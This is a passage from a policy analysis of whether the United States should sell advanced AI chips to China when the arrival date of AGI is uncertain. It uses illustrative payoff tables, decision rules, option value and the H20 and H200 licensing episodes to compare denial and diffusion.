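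The shortage also weakens the argument that American firms need Chinese revenue for research. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) models how losing Chinese customers could reduce American chipmakers' revenue and therefore their R&D. But China provided only about 2% of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data center revenue last quarter. Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the same three months, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). That is nearly 12 times its licensed chip sales to China, so it has plenty of money for research without them.

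ITIF's argument might apply better to smaller chipmakers, and it would apply to Nvidia if demand fell. A slump in AI investment, which is more likely if AGI is far off, could leave Nvidia with unsold chips and a need for Chinese customers.

### What is market share worth if AGI comes soon, or late?

If AGI arrives by 2030, market share in China will be worth little. The revenue would be small compared with what Nvidia earns elsewhere, and Chinese developers would have only a few years to become dependent on Nvidia's software before AI made switching easier. The chips would also add to China's compute when it mattered most. Sales to third countries would be worth more if American companies ran the data centers and could use them for their own work. But if those companies could get enough electricity in the United States, the same chips would be as useful in Texas and at less risk from Iranian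 missiles.

If AGI arrives in 2040, today's market share matters only if it lasts. If Nvidia lost 5% of its customers each year, about half of its 2026 customers would remain in 2040, but at 15% a year only a tenth would. Nobody has good data on how many customers will leave, and it will depend mostly on whether American chips are still the best. The collapse of Nvidia's market share in China shows how quickly governments can override customers' preferences.

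American chipmakers are more likely to win lasting market share in third countries than in China, because most of those countries will not make advanced chips of their own and many want access to American AI. If AGI is distant, selling to China could slow its chipmakers, but only if Nvidia has chips to spare, Huawei has too few customers, and Beijing allows the imports. At the end of 2026, however, Nvidia was selling all it could make, Huawei could not fill its orders, and Beijing was limiting purchases.

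## Which policy holds up better when the date is unknown?

Officials must decide whether to sell chips to China before they know when AGI will arrive. Their decision might turn out badly if they sell and AGI arrives in 2029, or if they refuse and it arrives in 2045.

One way to start is to list the possible futures and ask what each policy would do in them. Sullivan and Feldman's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (*Foreign Affairs*, January 2026) does this with three questions. Will AI progress accelerate toward superintelligence, or plateau for a long time with AI that is excellent at coding but poor at judgment? Will other countries find it easy or hard to copy breakthroughs? Is China racing to the frontier, or concentrating on adoption while it waits to imitate? Two possible answers to each question give eight futures, which Sullivan and Feldman call worlds.

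| World | AI progress | Catching up | China | Sullivan and Feldman on export controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Tighten them as far as Washington can enforce them, across the whole chip supply chain |
| Two | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Little, beyond keeping compute, model weights and talent secure |
| Three | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Essentially useless if China has good chips of its own, otherwise a way to buy time |
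| Four | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Nothing |
| Five | Plateau | Hard | Racing | Still valuable, but they should not hinder the spread of American AI abroad |
| Six | Plateau | Hard | Not racing | Little, beyond keeping critical elements at home |
| Seven | Plateau | Easy | Racing | Less useful, and in extreme cases harmful |
| Eight | Plateau | Easy | Not racing | Nothing |

When AGI arrives and whether AI plateaus are separate questions. AI could do most economically valuable work by 2030 and then stall well short of superintelligence, or superintelligence could arrive in 2045. But the questions overlap, because a short lead is most valuable when AI is about to improve very quickly.

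### Catching up can matter as much as the date

The case for controls is strongest in World One. If AI plateaus but nothing else changes, we are in World Five, where controls are still valuable. If catching up is easy, we are in World Three, where controls may be useless even though superintelligence is coming. Sullivan and Feldman's account therefore implies that chip policy could depend more on how easily China can copy American AI than on when superintelligence will come.

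The effect of chip controls also depends on why catching up is easy. If Chinese companies can catch up using Huawei's chips, denying them Nvidia's achieves very little. If they catch up by stealing models or training on their outputs, they still need chips to use the copies, so controls can slow them down. Copying is the better explanation for now, because Huawei produces about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia.

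In October 2026 Sullivan estimated that the United States was ahead by about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). How much that lead matters depends on the pace of progress. METR's time horizons are doubling every 3.6 months, so the models of a lab six months behind can manage tasks only about a third as long as the leader's can. A writer for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, doubts that such a lead would give the United States a monopoly. Chinese labs would probably follow closely behind an American superintelligence, so the advantage would have to be decisive immediately.

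Sullivan and Feldman say almost nothing about export controls in the four worlds where China is not racing. This is a serious gap, because Beijing's reluctance to let companies buy the H200 suggests that the real world may be one of them. Denial could matter even if China isn't racing yet. In World Two, Sullivan and Feldman expect China to start racing "overnight" if the United States reaches superintelligence, and it would start with whatever chips it had already bought.

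American policy can also change which world comes about. Sullivan and Feldman point out that tighter export controls make catching up harder, and that Beijing will decide whether to race partly based on how hard it thinks catching up would be. Denial might therefore turn World Three into World One. It might also have the opposite effect if it drives China to build a chip industry that no longer needs American suppliers.

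Sullivan and Feldman advise officials to choose the most likely world as a base case and test each policy against it. Officials should then look for policies that also hold up in the most dangerous worlds, and avoid those that would do great damage if the base case is wrong. But Sullivan and Feldman do not say how likely a dangerous world must be before it should determine the policy, and working that out takes some arithmetic.

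### An example with two dates

Suppose AGI will arrive either soon or late, and Washington must choose once between denying China chips and selling them to everyone, including China. The table scores each outcome for American security and influence. The scores are invented and only illustrate the reasoning.

| | AGI soon | AGI late |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | 10 | 2 |
| Diffusion, including to China | 0 | 8 |

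Let *p* be the probability that AGI comes soon. Denial's expected score is 10*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 8*p*. Diffusion's is 8(1 − *p*), or 8 − 8*p*. The two are equal when *p* is 37.5%, and denial scores higher when *p* is above that.

At the working estimate of a 30% chance of AGI by the end of 2030, diffusion scores 5.6 and denial 4.4. At 40%, an equally reasonable estimate, denial scores 5.2 and diffusion 4.8. With these scores, two sensible people could choose opposite policies because their forecasts differ by an amount neither could justify.

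The threshold depends only on the gaps between the two policies. Call denial's advantage if AGI is soon *S*, which here is 10 − 0 = 10. Call diffusion's advantage if AGI is late *L*, which is 8 − 2 = 6. Choosing denial gains *S* with probability *p* and loses *L* with probability 1 − *p*, so denial is better when *pS* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*. Rearranging gives the general rule:

*p* > *L* / (*L* + *S*)

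Here that is 6/16, or 37.5%. The next table applies the rule to other values of *S*, using the low end, the working estimate and the high end of the defensible range for the probability of AGI by 2030.

| Size of *S* | Denial wins above | If *p* is 10% | If *p* is 30% | If *p* is 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of *L* | 67% | Diffusion | Diffusion | Diffusion |
| Equal to *L* | 50% | Diffusion | Diffusion | Denial |
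| Twice *L* | 33% | Diffusion | Diffusion | Denial |
| Four times *L* | 20% | Diffusion | Denial | Denial |
| Ten times *L* | 9% | Denial | Denial | Denial |

If *S* is more than nine times *L*, denial is the better policy at every probability from 10% to 60%, so disagreement about timelines within that range doesn't affect the choice. If *S* is less than two-thirds of *L*, diffusion is better throughout the range. At the 30% estimate, denial is better if *S* is at least 2.3 times *L*.

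### What happens when chips leak

The scores above assume that denial works well. Chatham House argues that rapidly growing demand for AI makes export controls difficult to enforce, and Chinese companies already get many American chips through smuggling and rental. These scores, also invented, allow for leaks:

| | AGI soon | AGI late |
|---|---|---|
| Leaky denial | 5 | 2 |
| Diffusion, including to China | 2 | 8 |

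If AGI is soon, denial now scores 5 instead of 10, because China gets many of the chips anyway. Diffusion scores 2 instead of 0, because open sales would add less to what China already had. *S* falls to 3 while *L* stays at 6, so the threshold rises to 6/9, or 67%, which is above the whole 10–60% range.

Sullivan's own figures suggest that China gets around the chip controls on a very large scale. At the October event he said that China makes only about 4% as many chips as Nvidia, but that smuggling and remote access raise its effective share to nearly 40%. The Harvard Crimson does not say what this is a share of. If it is a share of Nvidia's output, China is gaining about 7.6 million H100-equivalents this year, more than the 5.7 million it might gain if Washington allowed open sales. The figure is therefore probably too high or measures something else, but if it were right, denial would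 be withholding very little.

Leaks also reduce the harm denial does, an effect the table leaves out. Smuggled chips keep Chinese labs on Nvidia's software, and Nvidia still earns revenue from them. If leaky denial scored 4 instead of 2 when AGI is late, *L* would be 4 and the threshold would be 57%. That is still much higher than 37.5%, so an official who wants denial to be the right choice has a strong reason to stop the leaks.

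### Rules that don't use a probability

Someone who distrusts every forecast might prefer a rule that doesn't depend on *p*. One such rule is to choose the policy with the best worst case. Without leaks, denial's lowest score is 2 and diffusion's is 0, so following this rule means choosing denial.

Another way to compare the policies is by *regret*, the gap between a policy's score at a given date and the best score available at that date. Without leaks, denial has no regret if AGI is soon and a regret of 6 if it is late. Diffusion has a regret of 10 if AGI is soon and none if it is late. An official who wants to minimize the maximum regret would choose denial, because its maximum is 6 and diffusion's is 10.

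With leaks, the two policies tie under the worst-case rule, because each has a lowest score of 2. Diffusion is now better under the regret rule, because its largest regret is 3, compared with 6 for denial.

When denial is better at one date and diffusion at the other, minimizing the largest regret leads to the same choice as comparing expected scores with a 50% chance that AGI comes soon, so it doesn't avoid the timeline question. Denial's largest regret is *L* and diffusion's is *S*, so the regret rule favors denial whenever *S* is larger than *L*. Denial has the better expected score when the probability that AGI comes soon is above *L* / (*L* + *S*), and this threshold is below 50% whenever *S* is larger than *L*.

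With two policies and two dates, minimizing regret leads to the same choice as treating the dates as equally likely. Someone who believes the chance is 30% but follows the regret rule would choose denial on the leak-free scores, even though their forecast favors diffusion. The two methods can lead to different choices once a third policy, such as a hedged one, is available.

The worst-case rule has a different weakness. Suppose researchers found a way to make early AGI safer, adding 3 points to both policies' scores if AGI is soon. Without leaks, denial would then score 13 if AGI is soon and 2 if it is late, while diffusion would score 3 and 8. The gap between the policies would be unchanged at each date, but diffusion would now have the better worst case, 3 against 2. The rule would therefore switch the country from denial to diffusion because of research that has nothing to do with chips.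 It would also choose denial on the original scores even if the chance of early AGI were one in a thousand.

People drawn to the worst-case rule often think that losing an AI race to China would be far worse than losing market share. They can include that belief in the scores. If diffusion scored −20 instead of 0 when AGI is soon, *S* would be 30, and denial would be the better choice if the probability of AGI soon were above 17%. This would give a very bad outcome heavy weight while still taking its probability into account.

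### Dates that are too soon, and dates in between

A real decision requires considering more than two dates. An official can multiply denial's advantage over diffusion at each date by the probability that AGI arrives then, and add up the results. Denial is the better policy if the total is positive.

A refused license takes one to two years to weaken Chinese models, so denial may gain very little if AGI arrives in 2027. The next table shows an odd result of this delay, using invented forecasts and denial's advantage from the leak-free example.

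| When AGI arrives | Denial's advantage | Forecaster who expects 2027 | Forecaster who expects 2028 or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2027 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
| 2028–2030 | 10 | 10% | 40% |
| After 2030 | −6 | 40% | 60% |
| Total for denial | | −1.4 | +0.4 |

The forecaster who expects AGI in 2027 gives it a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, while the other gives it 40%, but the first has less reason to refuse a license today. Denial's advantage in 2027 may be greater than zero, because a Chinese lab that copied an American AGI in 2028 would still need chips to run it and would lack the refused shipment. An advantage of 2.8 points in 2027 would be enough to make denial the better choice for both forecasters.

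The years from 2031 to 2040 also need a score. The working estimates give a 30% chance of AGI by the end of 2030, 25% for the following decade and 45% for later or never. Without leaks, denial scores 10 points higher than diffusion if AGI comes by the end of 2030, and 6 points lower if it comes after 2040 or never. Weighted by probability, the gain is 3.0 and the loss is 2.7, so the result depends on the decade in between. Denial wins unless it scores more than 1.2 points below diffusion in that decade, and it could well do better than that because controls would have had time to work. With leaks, denial would need to score more than 7.2 points above diffusion in that decade, which is over twice the advantage it would have with leaks if AGI came by the end of 2030.

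### Robust decision making

RAND analysts Lempert and Popper developed *robust decision making* for decisions like this one, in which people agree on neither the odds nor the model of how actions lead to outcomes. They began work on it in the early 1990s, while studying climate change and eastern Europe's move from communism to market economies. They look for actions that do reasonably well compared with the alternatives whatever happens, even if another action would be better in the most likely future.

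*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes a method that starts with a plan, whereas analysts usually predict the future first and then find the best plan for it. Analysts using this method run a computer model of the plan hundreds or thousands of times, with different assumptions each time, and search the results for the combinations of assumptions that make the plan fail. Decision-makers can then change the plan to protect it against those failures and test it again, or decide that the protection isn't worth it.

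In 2007, RAND tested the long-range plan of a Southern California water agency in 200 possible futures. In nearly 120 of them, the plan cost at least 20% more than the agency's best estimate. The analysts varied six uncertain factors, but the high costs came mainly when three conditions occurred together: less rain, less of that rain reaching the underground reserves, and a larger effect of climate change on imported water. If only one or two occurred, the plan generally did well. The agency could therefore prepare for the combination of all three instead of arguing about climate forecasts in general.

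Congress's debate over terrorism insurance is a closer parallel to the argument about chips. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the government promised to cover part of insurers' losses from very large attacks. When Congress considered renewing the program in 2007, it wanted to know whether renewal would save taxpayers money. RAND varied 17 factors and found that the amount a future Congress would pay uninsured property owners mattered as much as the chance of another large attack. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office had assumed that Congress would pay these owners nothing, so they concluded that the program would cost taxpayers money. RAND found that the program would save money under a wide range of other assumptions, and Congress renewed it.

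People who argue about chips solely in terms of the AGI date, the obvious uncertainty, may be making the same kind of mistake. The result in the example changes greatly with the number of chips that leak. Leaks are also easier to study than the date of AGI, and Washington has some control over them.

Lempert and colleagues recommend asking what one would have to believe to choose one option over another. Under the threshold formula, an official choosing chip denial at a 30% chance of early AGI has to believe that denial gains at least 2.3 times as much if AGI comes early as it loses if AGI comes late. Officials who disagree about when AGI will arrive can still discuss whether that is true.

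A robust policy would also have to score acceptably at both dates. If that means at least 4, neither denial nor diffusion qualifies, with or without leaks. That is a good reason to look for a third option, although a compromise could also do badly at both dates.

RAND has also applied the method to defense. In *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty*, Lempert, Warren and colleagues (2016) used it to evaluate the mix of munitions the military should plan for, and found one strategy that was robust across a wide range of futures. Chip policy is probably harder to model. A water agency can calculate the cost of a shortage, but nobody has a tested model of how a million extra chips would change the balance of power between China and the United States. Running an untested model thousands of times would show which assumptions affect its results, but different assumptions may matter in reality.

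Counting the futures in which a policy succeeds still relies on assumed probabilities, because the analyst chooses how many futures of each kind to include. If AGI arrives early in 80 of 100 futures, denial will probably look robust, but an analyst who included only 20 such futures might conclude the opposite. Testing policies this way is therefore better for finding the conditions under which a policy fails than for adding up its successes and failures.

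### Is it safer to plan for early AGI?

Some people think officials should plan for an early AGI even if it is unlikely, because being unprepared would do much more harm than preparing too soon. In the formula, they take *S* to be much larger than *L*. Sarma and colleagues set out both sides of this argument in their review for RAND, but they discuss preparation for AGI in general, not chip exports.

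If AI transformed the economy in the early 2030s and the government had not prepared, companies might deploy dangerous systems without safeguards, and the United States might fall behind countries with a more coherent strategy. If the change came in 2050 instead, early preparation would have left the country with skilled staff and better ways of testing AI, which would be useful anyway. Preparing early therefore seems to reduce the risks of an early change while wasting little if the change comes late.

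Excessive caution causes harm that is hard to see. Rules written too early can favor large companies over new ones, and nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued. Sarma and colleagues warn that officials who give too much weight to catastrophic risks can justify almost any precaution.

The insurance argument is weaker for chip denial than for testing laboratories. A laboratory built in 2027 can still test AI if AGI arrives in 2050, but by then decades of denial might have left the United States with fewer customers and a stronger Chinese competitor. Denial is good insurance only if *L* is small, and much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether it is.

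The argument can also exaggerate *S* by including the full harm of losing a race rather than only the difference that denial makes. Suppose that losing would do 100 points of harm and that denial cut the chance of it from 20% to 10%. *S* would then be 10, as in the leak-free example. If leaks meant that denial reduced the chance by only 3 percentage points, *S* would be 3, as in the leaky example, and the case for denial would be weaker even though losing would be just as harmful.

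Sarma and colleagues recommend basing security policy on the shorter plausible timelines, but keeping economic support for research, talent and infrastructure steady whatever the forecast. Chip controls are hard to classify this way because they are a security measure that also affects an industry.

Enforcement is easier to judge, because hiring more staff to track chips makes sense whenever AGI arrives. Staff who can trace a chip from a factory in Taiwan to a data center in Johor would help stop smuggling under denial. They would be just as useful if Washington sold freely to third countries and wanted to know whether the chips stayed there.

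Sullivan's case for chip denial does not rely on early AGI. In a 2025 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, he called AGI within a couple of years a "distinct possibility" that policy must allow for, but not a certainty even by 2030. His main argument was that advanced chips have major military uses and the United States should not supply them to a serious competitor. If AGI arrives late, that argument holds only if denial has minor downsides, as Sullivan believes it does.

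### What would change *S* and *L*?

If one policy were better at both dates, nobody would need to forecast when AGI will arrive. Sullivan comes close to claiming this for denial in *The Tech High Ground* (2026), which argues that China's drive for its own chips began before the controls and was not caused by them. If selling chips would not slow that drive or win lasting customers, *L* is zero or less, and denial is at least as good as diffusion at every date.

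alesziegler, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes the opposite position and would ease the controls whether superintelligence is near or far. This view makes sense if denial does more harm than good even when AGI is close. Ding gives one possible reason in ChinAI: tighter chip controls would undermine cooperation with China on AI safety, and a large American lead would not necessarily make AI safer. If the lost cooperation outweighed the lead, *S* would be negative. Sullivan doubts that China is currently ready for an agreement to slow down frontier AI, though he expects some diplomacy eventually. If he is right, denial sacrifices little cooperation for now.

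Most people believe that both *S* and *L* are positive, and better estimates would help them. For *S*, the most useful estimate is the amount of compute that denial withholds. Depending on the leaks, the resulting delay could be from four months to nearly two years, and *S* would be larger if the delay were longer.

*S* also depends on what a delay is worth. If Chinese labs could copy each breakthrough within weeks, *S* would be small no matter how many chips Washington withheld. Researchers could learn more about this now by measuring how long Chinese labs take to match each new American model and how much of their catching up depends on distillation.

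The main unknowns in *L* are how long customers stay and how much American sales would slow Chinese chipmakers. Sullivan's interviewer thought the case for controls would weaken if AGI had not arrived by 2030, because China might be able to build a chip industry in five years. That would make *L* large. But as long as Nvidia can sell every chip elsewhere and Huawei cannot fill its orders, the United States loses little by refusing a sale.

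If *L* were 1 instead of 6, even leaky denial, with an *S* of 3, would be the better policy at any probability above 25%, slightly below the working estimate of 30%. If Nvidia had spare chips and Beijing let companies buy them, *L* might return to 6 and the threshold to 67%. News about Nvidia's order book could therefore matter more to this decision than a new AGI forecast.

Sales to third countries need their own scores. Refusing chips to India or the UAE hinders China only if the chips would have leaked to China or Chinese companies would have rented them, so *S* is probably smaller. *L* is probably larger, because those countries are more likely to remain customers. If *S* were 2 and *L* were 6, refusal would be the better policy only if the probability of AGI arriving soon were above 75%, and an official could approve the sales without settling when AGI will arrive. But if most of the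 chips sold to a Malaysian buyer ended up in Shenzhen, the scores for China would apply.

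## Which choice is easier to undo?

BIS can change its licensing rules in a day, so Washington can choose a policy on selling chips to China now and change it after seeing how AI develops. Someone who finds denial and diffusion about equally good therefore has a reason to prefer whichever is easier to reverse.

### Option value

Economists call the value of keeping a choice open *option value*. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) developed the idea for decisions about nature. Henry's example was a planned highway around Paris that would destroy public forests. The government could postpone the road and still build it later, but felled forests would take generations to grow back.

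Suppose, using invented numbers, that the road is worth 10 and the forest will turn out to be worth either 4 or 14, with equal chances. The forest is worth 9 on average, so a planner who compares averages builds the road. But suppose waiting a year reveals what the forest is worth and reduces the payoff by 1. The planner can then build the road if the forest is worth 4, for a net 9, or keep the forest if it is worth 14, for a net 13. Waiting yields 11 on average, compared with 10 for building at once. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages make irreversible choices too often, even if they don't mind risk.

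Dixit and Pindyck (1994) applied similar reasoning to companies deciding when to build a factory or hire staff. A company that waits gets better, though never complete, information.

According to the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, waiting has this extra value only if the future is uncertain, the choice is hard to reverse and the decision-maker will learn something useful in time. The date of AGI is uncertain, and each year brings news about it. It is less clear which chip policy corresponds to leaving the forest standing. Washington can refuse to sell now and still sell later, which is an argument for treating denial as the cautious choice. But the OECD points out that the costs of a policy can be irreversible too, and denial may cause China to build factories that it will never close.

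### What each policy leaves behind

| Choice | How Washington would reverse it | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Selling chips to China | Stop issuing licenses and revoke existing ones | The delivered chips, for a few years, and the models and revenue they produce |
| Refusing to sell chips to China | Issue licenses, then hope that Beijing and Chinese companies want the chips | Extra Chinese factories, software for Huawei's chips, and distrust |
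| Renting compute to Chinese companies | Make the data center's operator cut them off | The models they trained |
| Selling China chipmaking equipment | Stop sales, spare parts and servicing | The machines, often for decades |

Nvidia (2026) told investors that it has no physical control of its products after a sale. Washington could forbid repairs and software updates, but the chips would keep running on the software they already had. They would become less important mainly as newer chips made them a small part of the total. A sale is therefore irreversible for a few years, which is a serious problem only if AGI arrives in those years.

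The effects of denial could last much longer. An engineer who has spent three years getting models to run well on Huawei's chips will keep that skill after Nvidia returns, and a new chip factory may operate for decades. However, a factory counts against denial only if China would not have built it anyway.

So each policy is hardest to undo in the future where it does worst. Washington will not be able to recall the chips it sold in 2027 if AGI arrives in 2029. Denial does worst if AGI is still far off in 2040, and by then Washington will not be able to recover the customers it turned away.

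### The H20 episode

The US government has already tried reversing its policy in both directions on one product, the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia sells for the Chinese market. On April 9, 2025, it told Nvidia that selling H20s to China would require a license, because the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Five days later it said the requirement would last for "the indefinite future", as Nvidia (2025) disclosed at the time.

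The halt took effect immediately. Nvidia (2025) reported that it had sold $4.6 billion of H20s earlier in the quarter and could not ship another $2.5 billion. The US government therefore blocked about a third of that quarter's H20 sales, but it could not take back the chips already sold. Nvidia also expected to lose about $8 billion of H20 sales in the following quarter.

Washington had restricted H20 sales indefinitely, but about three months later, in July, it said they could resume, and in August it began issuing licenses. By then Chinese authorities had sent companies notices discouraging them from using the H20, especially for government or national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said H20 sales could still reach $5 billion in the coming quarter if "geopolitical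 issues" receded, Fortune (2025) reported. Nvidia sold only about $60 million of H20s under the new licenses.

The collapse has several possible causes. The halt had just shown that American supplies were unreliable. On July 15 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said on television that the aim was to sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology. According to a *Financial Times* report that Tom's Hardware cites, some senior Chinese leaders found this insulting, and China stepped up its efforts to replace foreign chips. Beijing also raised its questions about hidden vulnerabilities in the H20 after bills in Congress called for mandatory features in exported chips.

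The halt, together with what American politicians said around that time, probably did damage that Washington could not repair by issuing licenses. Chinese companies had been buying billions of dollars' worth of H20s each quarter until April, and the chip had not changed. Beijing might have discouraged the H20 even without the halt, though, since it had been trying for years to depend less on American chips.

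The same thing happened with the better H200. Washington began issuing licenses in February 2026, but in July US commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that very few of the chips had reached mainland China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). In August Beijing let ByteDance and Tencent import some, case by case. Each company had American permission for up to 100,000 chips, but most of those had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

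By November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At $34,000 each they would be worth about $20 billion, more than eight times the licensed sales Nvidia reported for its latest quarter, so customers had probably not paid for most of them. If Nvidia still owns the chips, it may be able to sell them elsewhere. If Chinese companies own them, Washington has left Beijing to decide when they enter China, and Beijing could admit them at any time, including when AGI looks close.

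Both episodes show that Washington can stop sales alone but needs Beijing's agreement to restart them. Denial is therefore harder to undo than the licensing rules suggest. Nvidia warns that even if Washington allowed sales, China could also rewrite its energy-efficiency standards for data centers to exclude Nvidia's chips.

But this evidence is also a problem for people who favor selling. If Beijing can turn away billions of dollars' worth of chips that Chinese companies want, it could also have taken away any customers Nvidia won through years of uninterrupted sales. The United States may therefore have lost a market through denial that it would have lost anyway.

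### Cutting off rented compute

An American cloud company can end a Chinese customer's access within minutes, because the customer never has the chips. The US government has less power over a data center in Malaysia that a local company owns. The US rule on remote access from November 2026 is a test of how much power it has over such data centers.

The rule covers data centers anywhere that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. According to Morrison Foerster, the threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a BIS measure for chips. That is roughly 760 H100s. Operators cannot avoid the rule by splitting a customer's work among several linked sites. It also applies if an operator buys chips for other customers and later rents them to a Chinese one.

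Operators that were already renting out more than this have 90 days from November 19 to get a license. Otherwise, BIS says, they may "face future export restrictions". That threat will matter to an operator that hopes to buy Nvidia's next chips, but less to one that already has all the chips it wants. Some may also fight in court, since Morrison Foerster thinks several of BIS's claims about whether earlier rental deals were legal can be contested.

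Ninety days is also long enough for a Chinese lab to finish a training run and copy the model to a computer in China. After a cutoff, the lab would lose future compute but keep the models it had already trained. Washington could give less notice if AGI looked close, though it would then break more contracts with companies that had followed the rules.

Renting is still much easier to reverse than selling. If AGI looked close in 2029, Washington could take back most of the compute that Chinese companies were renting, but none of the chips they had bought.

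### Could Washington find a chip, or switch it off?

The US government could undo more of a sale if the chips transmitted their location. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, proposed requiring a way to verify the location of exported AI chips.

One way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a server in a known place. The server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key that only it holds and sends it back. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip takes two milliseconds or less, the chip must be within 200 kilometers of the server. A chip in Johor, Malaysia, could easily answer a server in nearby Singapore in that time. If smugglers moved it to Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometers away, the round trip would take at least 26 milliseconds. Smugglers can make a chip look farther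 away by delaying its answer, but they can't make it look closer, because they can't speed up the signal.

They could cheat the check by extracting the chip's secret key and answering from a computer in Singapore. They could also disconnect the chip, which would alert the authorities but not bring it back. The check also doesn't reveal who is using the chip, so a data center in Johor could pass every test while renting all its computing power to a company in Shenzhen.

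Location checks would therefore help Washington enforce denial and make sales to third countries safer, but they would do almost nothing to make sales to China easier to undo. If Alibaba legally buys chips and installs them in Hangzhou, a check would only confirm their location.

To undo that sale, Washington would need a way to slow the chips down or disable them remotely. Nvidia warns investors that the government could require such mechanisms, which it argues could make chips vulnerable to attack and reduce demand. The company has an interest in avoiding the requirement, but the H20 supports its point about demand, because Beijing became suspicious of that chip when Congress had only proposed new features. A Chinese company should not rely on a chip that Washington can switch off in a crisis, so the easier a sale is to undo, the less likely it is to create the dependence that supporters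 of diffusion want.

### The example with learning

The earlier example gave each policy one score for early AGI and one for late AGI, because Washington could not change policy. Now suppose it can change policy once, when news about AGI arrives. The scores are still invented, and diffusion again includes sales to China.

| | AGI soon | AGI late | Expected score if the chance of AGI soon is 37.5% |
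|---|---|---|---|
| Denial, fixed | 10 | 2 | 5.0 |
| Diffusion, fixed | 0 | 8 | 5.0 |
| Denial, relaxed if AGI looks far off | 10 | 5 | 6.875 |
| Diffusion, tightened if AGI looks close | 3 | 8 | 6.125 |
| Diffusion, with a warning too late to act on | 0 | 8 | 5.0 |

If AGI arrives late, relaxing a policy of denial raises its score from 2 to 5, but not to 8, because some customers have already left and China has already built some factories. If AGI arrives soon, tightening controls raises diffusion's score from 0 to 3, but not to 10, because China keeps the chips it has already bought.

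At 37.5% the two fixed policies tie. Once Washington can change course, denial is ahead by 0.75 points, because being able to learn is worth 1.875 points to a government that starts with denial and 1.125 to one that starts with diffusion. Traeger (2014) explains in *On option values in environmental and resource economics* that economists have used "option value" for two slightly different things. One is the value of learning to someone who has kept the choice open, like the 1.875 points. The other is the net benefit of keeping it open when learning is possible, which is closer to the 0.75.

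Denial's advantage is fragile, because diffusion would come out ahead if relaxed denial scored less than 3.8 when AGI is late. The H20 episode suggests that its score of 5 may be too high, since Washington recovered almost none of the H20 market by issuing licenses. But if Beijing is determined to keep American chips out, diffusion's score of 8 is also too high. If both scores fell by the same amount, denial's lead would not change.

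Learning also lowers the probability of early AGI above which denial is the better policy, from 37.5% to 30%. That happens to be the working estimate of the chance of AGI by the end of 2030. At 30%, diffusion leads denial by 5.6 to 4.4 if policies are fixed, but the two tie at 6.5 if governments can change course.

An official who favors denial would gain more by stopping leaks than by keeping the policy flexible. If smuggling and chip rental reduce denial's score to 5 in the case where AGI comes soon, and the other scores with learning stay the same, the threshold is 60%.

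A remote off switch would help diffusion. If it gave tightened diffusion a score of 6 when AGI is soon, diffusion would lead denial by 7.25 to 6.875, assuming a 37.5% chance that AGI is soon. But if distrust of the switch lowered diffusion's score when AGI is late from 8 to below 7.4, denial would lead again.

### How early would the warning have to come?

A government that starts with denial can learn that AGI is late by waiting, but one that starts with diffusion needs advance warning that AGI is coming early. A refused license takes one to two years to weaken Chinese models, so to affect an AGI that arrives in early 2029, Washington would have to stop sales in 2027 or very early in 2028. If the warning came later than that, diffusion's score at 37.5% would fall back to 5.0.

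Signs that AGI is close may also be hard to recognize. An official who had promised to stop selling chips when they appeared would have had to decide whether METR's heavily redacted findings at Anthropic were reason enough.

Suppose Washington had accepted Brookings' judgment in February 2026 that AI progress had stalled, and had begun selling its best chips to China. It could have stopped the sales when the judgment proved false in April, but it could not have recovered the chips that had already arrived. As long as early AGI is the bigger danger, Washington should therefore demand stronger evidence before relaxing chip controls than before tightening them.

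Waiting too long for that evidence could also make denial harder to reverse. Huawei will probably remain about four years behind Nvidia until 2030, so Chinese companies would still have good reasons to buy American chips if Washington relaxed its controls before then, but by 2036 they might not. Strict controls on chipmaking equipment would give Washington longer to change course, because they slow the improvement of the Chinese chips that Nvidia would have to compete with.

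### Who would resist a change of policy?

The example assumes that Washington acts on the news it receives, but companies that profit from a policy will fight to keep it. AsiaOne reports that Huang lobbied for months before the government eased its rules on the H200 in January 2026. Open sales to China might be worth $83 billion a year, more than twice the annual rate that Nvidia expected from the H20 in mid-2025. If Washington tried to stop those sales because AGI looked close, Nvidia would have much more to lose than it did in 2025, and could use any ambiguity in the evidence to argue against the change.

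Loosening controls also meets resistance. If Washington allows chip sales to a Chinese lab that then builds a dangerous model, Washington will clearly be to blame, while the customers lost through denial can't be identified. Congress may also make the rules harder to relax by writing them into law, because repealing a law takes another vote in Congress, while the president can drop a BIS rule quickly. In October 2025 the Senate passed the GAIN AI Act as part of a defense bill, and Nvidia says the act would restrict the administration's freedom to change the Biden-era controls.

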